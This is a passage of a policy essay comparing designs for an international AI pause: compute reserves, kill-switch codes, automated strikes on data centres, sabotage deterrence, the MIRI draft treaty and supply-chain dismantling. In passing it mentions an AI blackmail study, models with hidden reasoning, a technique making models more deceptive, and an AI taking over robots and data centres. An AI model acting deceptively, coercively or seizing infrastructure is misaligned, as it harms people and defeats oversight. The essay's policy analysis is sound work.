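Permission codes could solve this, because a chip can require codes from several countries at once. Europe's chips could stop if either the United States or China withheld its code. But the risk of misuse grows with each country that has this power. If each had a 2% chance per year of cutting off a rival without good reason, the chance of at least one such cut-off within ten years would be 33% with two countries and 64% with five. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over who would get the power to destroy what, and thinks they could easily fail.

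### Remote shutdown and automatic decisions

A temporary shutdown might make the threat more credible. If the chips started again when the codes resumed, a government that suspected a violation could stop its rival's data centres for a week while inspectors investigated. It could act on weaker evidence than destruction would require, because a mistake would cost both countries a week of output instead of most of their economies.

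However, a milder punishment is easier to abuse, which the plan is meant to prevent. The parties could limit abuse by agreeing on how often and for how long a country may withhold its codes without proof. A temporary shutdown also leaves the chips intact, and if a defector has bypassed the codes, withholding them warns it that its rival is suspicious. A shutdown could therefore come before destroying the chips, but could not replace it.

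To deal with hesitation, Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the reserve grows. They would bomb the data centres when they detected a violation, without human approval. A potential defector could no longer hope that its rival would hesitate, and the response would not wait for days of deliberation.

The system would have to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly detected a violation on one day in 10,000, it would have a 31% chance of destroying a rival's data centres within ten years. With one such system on each side, the chance that at least one would do so is 52%. To bring this below 1%, each system's error rate would have to be no more than about one day in a million, and nobody could establish that rate by testing before switching the systems on. A defector, or a third country that wanted to hurt both sides, could also try to deceive the systems.

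Automation would be easiest to defend for violations that take little judgment to identify, such as a data centre cutting its monitoring connections and refusing entry to inspectors. It is unsuited to disputes that even experts would find hard to settle, such as whether a new training method is too dangerous. The parties could let a machine withhold the codes and leave destruction to people. That would speed up the first response without giving an AI system control over weapons during a pause meant to find out whether such systems can be trusted.

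### Deterrence by sabotage

Plan A's arrangement resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, states deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically attacking a data centre. In the launch discussion, Hendrycks complained that Plan A did not mention MAIM, which he regards as the more general idea, and the AI Futures Project promised to add a footnote.

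MAIM does not need a treaty or data centres abroad, because states can already threaten sabotage. Its threats are also easier to carry out. Secretly corrupting a rival's training run requires little of the saboteur, and the victim may not know whom to blame. A state can begin with a small act and escalate if the project continues. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

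But sabotage is less suited to a world with a large compute reserve. A spoiled training run sets a project back by weeks or months but leaves the chips in place, so the saboteur has to succeed repeatedly. It also has to get into well-guarded systems, and a pause would give both sides time to improve their security. If covert methods failed, the saboteur would have to attack data centres on its rival's home territory, which risks the kind of war Plan A's foreign sites are supposed to avoid.

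*To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls MAIM the best attempt so far at an international framework for deterrence in AI, but finds it weaker than nuclear deterrence, partly because more than two actors compete. Plan A has the same problem once a third power catches up. Like MAIM, it also depends on governments agreeing about which projects are dangerous enough to attack.

The two approaches could work at different times. Plan A's removable data centres would take years to build, and until then a government could stop a defector only by sabotage or open attack. The compute reserve would still be small this early in the agreement, so a delay of a few months could be enough for the parties to resume negotiations. By 2040, the same delay would do little to offset a reserve thousands of times as large as the compute the world started with.

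## Limiting the amount of compute instead

Governments that doubt they could destroy a huge reserve of compute in time can choose not to build one. Some proposals cap training runs and chip production, and others would dismantle the chip industry. If such an agreement failed, the race would start more slowly than if Plan A failed in its later years. These limits would leave less compute for safety research, and some proposals would leave much less than others.

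### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto changes to the rules. The draft sets these limits on training:

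| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set a ceiling below that to leave a margin for better methods.

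The draft measures stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Within 120 days, every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At the precision the draft uses for counting, an H100 can perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. If 16 of them work at 40% of their maximum speed, together they perform

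16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second

At that rate they need about 18 days for 10^22 FLOP and five years for 10^24. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years by assuming 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the speed. Under either set of assumptions, someone with an unmonitored cluster could reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

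Better methods would change this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that took 10^24 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^22, and the 16 chips could train it in 68 days. The draft therefore restricts research too. This is consistent with Barnett's finding that a limit of eight H100s would have prevented only about half of the innovations studied.

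The restrictions cover research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread across many small sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research could continue under monitoring and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this monitoring conceivable. They admit a handful of people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

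The agreement might not prevent a large overhang, because existing chips could keep running finished models and factories could keep making new chips as long as inspectors tracked them. The coalition's leaders could cap annual production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Without a cap, the stock of chips could grow as it does in Plan A. The production cap therefore does more than the training limits to keep a later race slow.

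A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its chips. If it raced instead, other members could sabotage or attack its data centres, and the rest would agree not to retaliate for justified attacks. A government that had decided to race would probably keep its chips and gamble that nobody would attack. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as mutual kill switches and data centres in third countries, but leave them out of the draft.

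### What safety research the agreement permits

The draft has no general exemption for safety research. Its technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities it considered safe, even above 10^24 FLOP, but the United States or China could veto these exceptions. The research restrictions apply only to work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify, so many safety projects fall outside them.

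Researchers could still test and monitor existing models, which takes only inference. They could also do a great deal of alignment training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 85 million tokens, needs

6 × 10^11 × 8.5 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP

The 85 million tokens match the largest set of scenarios in Anthropic's blackmail study, and the compute required is 1/200 of the approval threshold. Researchers could compare many versions of the model without seeking approval, unless inspectors counted the whole series as one run.

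Other work would need an exception. By the earlier estimate, a full set of interpretability tools for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the ceiling if inspectors treat the set as a single training run. Researchers could perhaps train the tools for each layer separately to stay under it. They could not build a frontier-sized model whose flaw develops over a long training run. They could train a series of models up to 10^24 FLOP to see how a failure changes with size, but the largest would need approval.

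New training methods would face the greatest difficulty. A safety team could try one in a small experiment, but above 10^22 FLOP it would have to wait until the method was on the approved list. If the technical body thought the method would also make models much more capable, it could ban the research. Such a body might have banned RLHF in 2017 if anyone had foreseen how much it would improve chatbots, and it might also have banned much of the work on supervising stronger models.

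The agreement's approach to AI systems that do research is already out of date. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. AI systems now do a large share of the research at leading companies. An updated agreement would therefore need a way to check what existing models work on, and a separate exemption for AI systems that do safety research.

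Scher and colleagues would not regard losing the use of AI systems to do research as a decisive objection to limiting compute. They think a very cautious developer might succeed in using AI to solve alignment within a few years, but they call this "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to use. The draft leaves most alignment work until the halt is secure and countries can direct resources to it. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require that alignment research has had years of successes and that there is broad agreement that its methods work.

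### Plan S and the chip supply chain

Plan S is a longer and more complete halt. Kokotajlo's team described it alongside Plan A because they consider it a serious alternative, and one of them wrote that it "might even be better". One supporter would like it to last more than 25 years. But if the data centres survived and the halt failed early, the world would be in the same position as before the halt.

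A participant in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion proposed a way to prevent this. China, the United States and its allies would destroy a large part of the existing chips, the chip factories, the most advanced machines in them and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that much of their practical knowledge was lost. The participant expects that rebuilding all this and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, even if everyone worked as fast as they could. Scher and colleagues similarly say a country might need a decade or more.

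Both figures are guesses, but the industry is unusually concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. It produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Rebuilding might go faster than the original development, because a state could start again with older kinds of chips and its engineers would know that the modern ones are possible. But even five years would give other governments far more time to respond than the days or weeks in Davidson's calculation for Plan A.

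The remaining chips would also wear out, which would shrink the overhang without any further destruction. The participant believes that most chips fail after about five years. If a fifth of the chips still working failed each year and nobody could replace them, about a third would be left after five years and about a ninth after ten.

The participant's main argument for this plan is that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. The participant imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new dataset. Its model seems slightly smarter, but the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies are using something similar. Months later, tests suggest that the technique makes models more deceptive, and the president has to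 bargain with other leaders to reverse its adoption. The participant doubts that regulating ideas in this way could slow progress more than twofold.

This story is not evidence, but it describes a realistic difficulty for Plan A. The plan relies on regulators to hold back algorithms, and a dangerous dataset is much harder to recognise than a chip factory.

One of Plan A's authors replied that scarce compute would help covert projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has vastly more, but in Plan S it might be the most powerful cluster in the world. By 2040, the country might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over how to restart AI development elsewhere dragged on.

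The participant answered that spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering such a project, and that countries serious enough to blow up their own factories would then bomb it. The project also could not easily replace worn-out chips. If it did build a more capable AI, there would be few robots and data centres for that AI to take over, whereas under Plan A there would be an enormous number. The author did not think the comparison was obvious either way.

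Dismantling the supply chain would do heavy economic damage. The participant guesses that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as severe as the one caused by dismantling the supply chain, because investors could not be sure that Plan A's initial halt would end. That comparison makes Plan S look less extreme, but it leaves out the services that customers would lose as the chips wore out.

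Plan S gives safety researchers the most time and the least compute. They could work on theory and, if the rules allowed it, study existing models on the remaining chips. Some supporters want to use the decades to make people more intelligent, mainly through genetics, and leave alignment to the next generation. Plan A questions whether this would help soon enough, since widespread change would take at least 40 years, and warns that some of those smarter people might build superintelligence faster. Another author objects more generally that a halt without more capable AI, or heavy use of AI for research, would bring much less benefit than Plan A. That objection again depends on whether current methods can lead to safe AI.

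### Scarce chips and better algorithms

Two other proposals would limit hardware but let software advance. A participant in the launch discussion who had worked on the Plan A project for months calls one of them Plan A*. It keeps many parts of Plan A, but governments slow AI down mainly by restricting the supply of compute. Algorithms keep improving, but much more slowly because researchers have fewer chips for experiments. The participant thinks that in many cases this would provide 15 to 30 years of extra time by itself. A reply in the same discussion ranked it among about five plans that can compete with Plan A, and one of Plan A's authors has said it would be easier to enforce.

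Suppose unrestricted research would produce dangerous AI in three years. Under the square-root model, stretching that to 15 years would require slowing research to a fifth of its usual pace by cutting compute to 4% of its unrestricted level. Stretching it to 30 years would require slowing research to a tenth of its usual pace by cutting compute to 1%. Smaller cuts might be enough, because a shortage of chips also limits the size of training runs and the number of AI researchers. Still, governments would probably have to switch off or remove most existing chips, and ending production alone would not be enough at first.

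Plan A* would permit any safety research that could get chips, but safety researchers would have to compete for a small supply. If governments cut compute to 4% of today's level and reserved a quarter of that for safety, safety research would get 1% of today's total, which may be more than it gets now. In the earlier example of a company without limits, safety and other research together used 4% of the chips, while capabilities research used 66%. A severe cut might not have to reduce safety research much if it fell mainly on other uses.

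Davidson's essay for Forethought proposes a milder policy, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but keep existing hardware. Capabilities would then rise slowly through better software. Because the stock of chips would not grow, an intelligence explosion would not become hundreds of times as fast if the ban broke down. Companies would also use new algorithms as they developed them, so a defector would have fewer banned ones to start using.

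The main drawback is that capability gained from better software is likely to be less safe than capability gained from more chips. With plenty of chips, developers can build very large models that reason in readable text, but on fixed hardware they may have to turn to smaller models with hidden reasoning to make progress. Davidson accepts that this is a big disadvantage, but points out that somebody will eventually have to align models with hidden reasoning, or governments will have to ban them forever. Highly capable models with readable reasoning would do that alignment work under Plan A, while under Davidson's plan less capable models would have to help, with less risk that the pause collapses.

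Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but favours trying software first because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments will learn a lot during the first years of a pause, such as whether they can destroy data centres quickly and whether they can find covert projects. If they start with software and run into trouble, they can build more chips, although this takes time. If they start with chips and discover that they cannot remove them safely, they will have to destroy data centres and factories that have become enormously valuable, which few governments would do willingly.

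The argument holds for chips, but software progress is hard to reverse too, because researchers can't be made to forget an algorithm the way a data centre can be demolished. If a few years of software progress showed that hidden reasoning was too dangerous, the method would still exist. The algorithms developed in the meantime would also make the permitted chips more powerful, along with any chips added later. Davidson's order keeps more options open only if developers can keep the most dangerous methods secret or avoid looking for them.

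### Algorithms leak, but chips do not

The strongest reason to prefer chips to algorithms is that chips are harder to hide. People can steal or copy an algorithm without leaving a trace, and a covert project can use it at once. Chips are heavy, need electricity and stay where inspectors can count them. For this reason, one of Plan A's authors argues that if capabilities have to advance during a slowdown, they should advance through hardware. The extra chips also make up for the lower efficiency of safer methods.

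How much this matters depends on how many chips a covert project could hide. That author reports a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute (about 1.5 million H100-equivalents), with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 0.1% and 1.4%. The estimate assumes that the diversion begins a year before the agreement and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of it. The author thinks an American project could hide a similar share, but the group has studied that case less closely.

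Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. If one site held that many, it could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 11 hours at 40% utilisation. This shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can cross a border illegally, but not how many a state could keep hidden, because many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres that inspectors would find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

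Suppose a covert project has 0.5% of the world's compute in 2030, and everyone else's effective compute then grows 100-fold. The last column uses the earlier rule that speed rises with compute^0.7, and assumes that an intelligence explosion would take a year with all the world's compute in 2030.

| How the open projects advance | Covert project's effective compute (world in 2030 = 1) | Length of a covert intelligence explosion |
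|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many chips | 0.005 | about 41 years |
| Algorithms 100 times as efficient, of which a tenfold gain leaks | 0.05 | about 8 years |
| Algorithms 100 times as efficient, all of which leak | 0.5 | about 1.6 years |

The table probably exaggerates the danger of leaks, because multiplying the efficiency of algorithms may speed up research less than multiplying the number of chips by the same factor. Even so, the difference between the first row and the last is large enough to explain why Plan A favours limiting hardware. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

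Davidson suggests that companies could limit the leaks by improving their security and by favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale, which would be of little use to a project with few chips. They could also design their software for special hardware, so that it ran very inefficiently on anything else. These measures would make the middle row more likely than the last, but companies would have to give up good algorithms that also work at small scale, and inspectors would have to check that they did.

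Plan A puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the others to act, at around 20%. It puts the chance of a breakdown in the first ten years at 50%, although it expects slightly better outcomes from a breakdown than from a successful covert project. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the case for adding chips, because more chips mainly protect against the less likely failure and make the more likely one worse. Adding them makes sense only if the parties can remove them after a breakdown, or if the safety research they allow is worth the extra danger.

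### Sizing a reserve by breakout time

During a pause, governments could permit a moderate compute reserve and set its size by breakout time. This is how long an actor that leaves the agreement would need to build a dangerous system. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb, by limiting its centrifuges and enriched uranium. For compute, governments would estimate how long they need to detect a violation, agree on a response and carry it out, and then permit only as many chips as keep the breakout time at least that long.

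The rule for the speed of an intelligence explosion can be turned round for this purpose. If an explosion would take a year with the compute of 2030, and breakout time is the length of the explosion, the largest permitted stock is

permitted compute = (1 year / required breakout time)^(1/0.7)

as a multiple of the 2030 stock.

| Required breakout time | Largest permitted stock (world in 2030 = 1) |
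|---|---|
| 15 days | about 100 |
| 3 months | 7 |
| 6 months | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 1 |
| 2 years | 0.37 |
| 3 years | 0.21 |

Plan A passes the first row in 2033. Under Davidson's plan, the breakout time would stay at about one year if software did not improve, and would fall if it did. The table's figures are for a defector who controls the whole stock, so one with only part of it would need longer. If chips can't speed up every step of research, the true breakout times in the top rows would also be longer than the formula implies.

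One proposal modelled on the Iran deal recommends aiming for two to three years. Estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that a target of three years might turn out to be one year, which would still give slow institutions time to react, whereas a target of one year might turn out to be four months.

AI is harder to control in this way than uranium. A nearly dangerous AI system can help researchers build a dangerous one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the rest. The breakout time therefore depends on how capable the permitted models are as well as on the number of chips. A pause that allowed a more capable model might have to halve the number of chips to keep the same breakout time. If someone published a much better algorithm, the parties would have to permit fewer chips or less capable models. The same proposal would also destroy the weights of some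 of the strongest existing models. That would not help with open models, which anyone can download and which, by the proposal's estimate, are only six to eight months behind the frontier.

Even a strict limit would leave a lot of compute for safety research. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. A fifth of that, 40 million, could do the training for Chen's experiment on ten alignment failures in less than a tenth of a second at 40% utilisation. Most experiments like today's would easily fit within the limit. It would mainly rule out running enormous numbers of AI researchers or using methods with a very high safety tax. A reserve of this size is therefore a plausible compromise for people who value experiments but doubt that AI can compress centuries of research into a few years.

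### Comparing the designs

| Design | Safety work allowed | Overhang created | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Tests of existing models and small training runs; larger runs with approval | Existing chips, plus any growth in production that the leaders allow | A country leaves and keeps its chips |
| Plan S with a dismantled supply chain | Theory, and experiments on the remaining chips if the rules permit them | Very small, and shrinking as chips wear out | A covert project keeps working when nobody else can |
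| Plan A* | Any project that can get scarce chips | Small | Algorithms improve until even a small stock is dangerous |
| Davidson's software-first plan | Experiments on existing hardware, including work on hidden reasoning | Existing chips | Algorithms leak to covert projects |
| Plan A | Very large experiments, many AI researchers and a high safety tax | About 10,000 times the compute of 2030 by 2040 | The agreement fails and the chips survive |

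One of Plan A's authors estimates a 95% chance of a great future after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% after ten years of strict compute caps with no exemption for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's judgements, not based on data or a model, and that person helped write the plan with the highest estimate.

The first figure also assumes that the plan works, although the same author accepts a 50% chance of a breakdown. Failed caps might return the chance to 20%, while a failed Plan A might lower it to 10% because of the extra chips. If both kinds of slowdown fail half the time, the averages are 52.5% for Plan A and 35% for the caps. On these numbers, Plan A has the better chance even if it fails half the time and the caps never fail.

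The result depends heavily on the gap between 95% and 50%, and the author explains only part of it. The capped option has no exemption for safety research because the author assumes regulators could not tell it from capabilities research. But the MIRI draft already allows some exceptions, and Plan A* and Davidson's plan could reserve some of their compute for safety. Suppose such an exemption raises the chance under successful caps from 50% to 65%, and the chance under a successful Plan A is 80% instead of 95%. If the caps hold 60% of the time because there is less to gain by breaking them, they average 47%, compared with 45% for Plan A.
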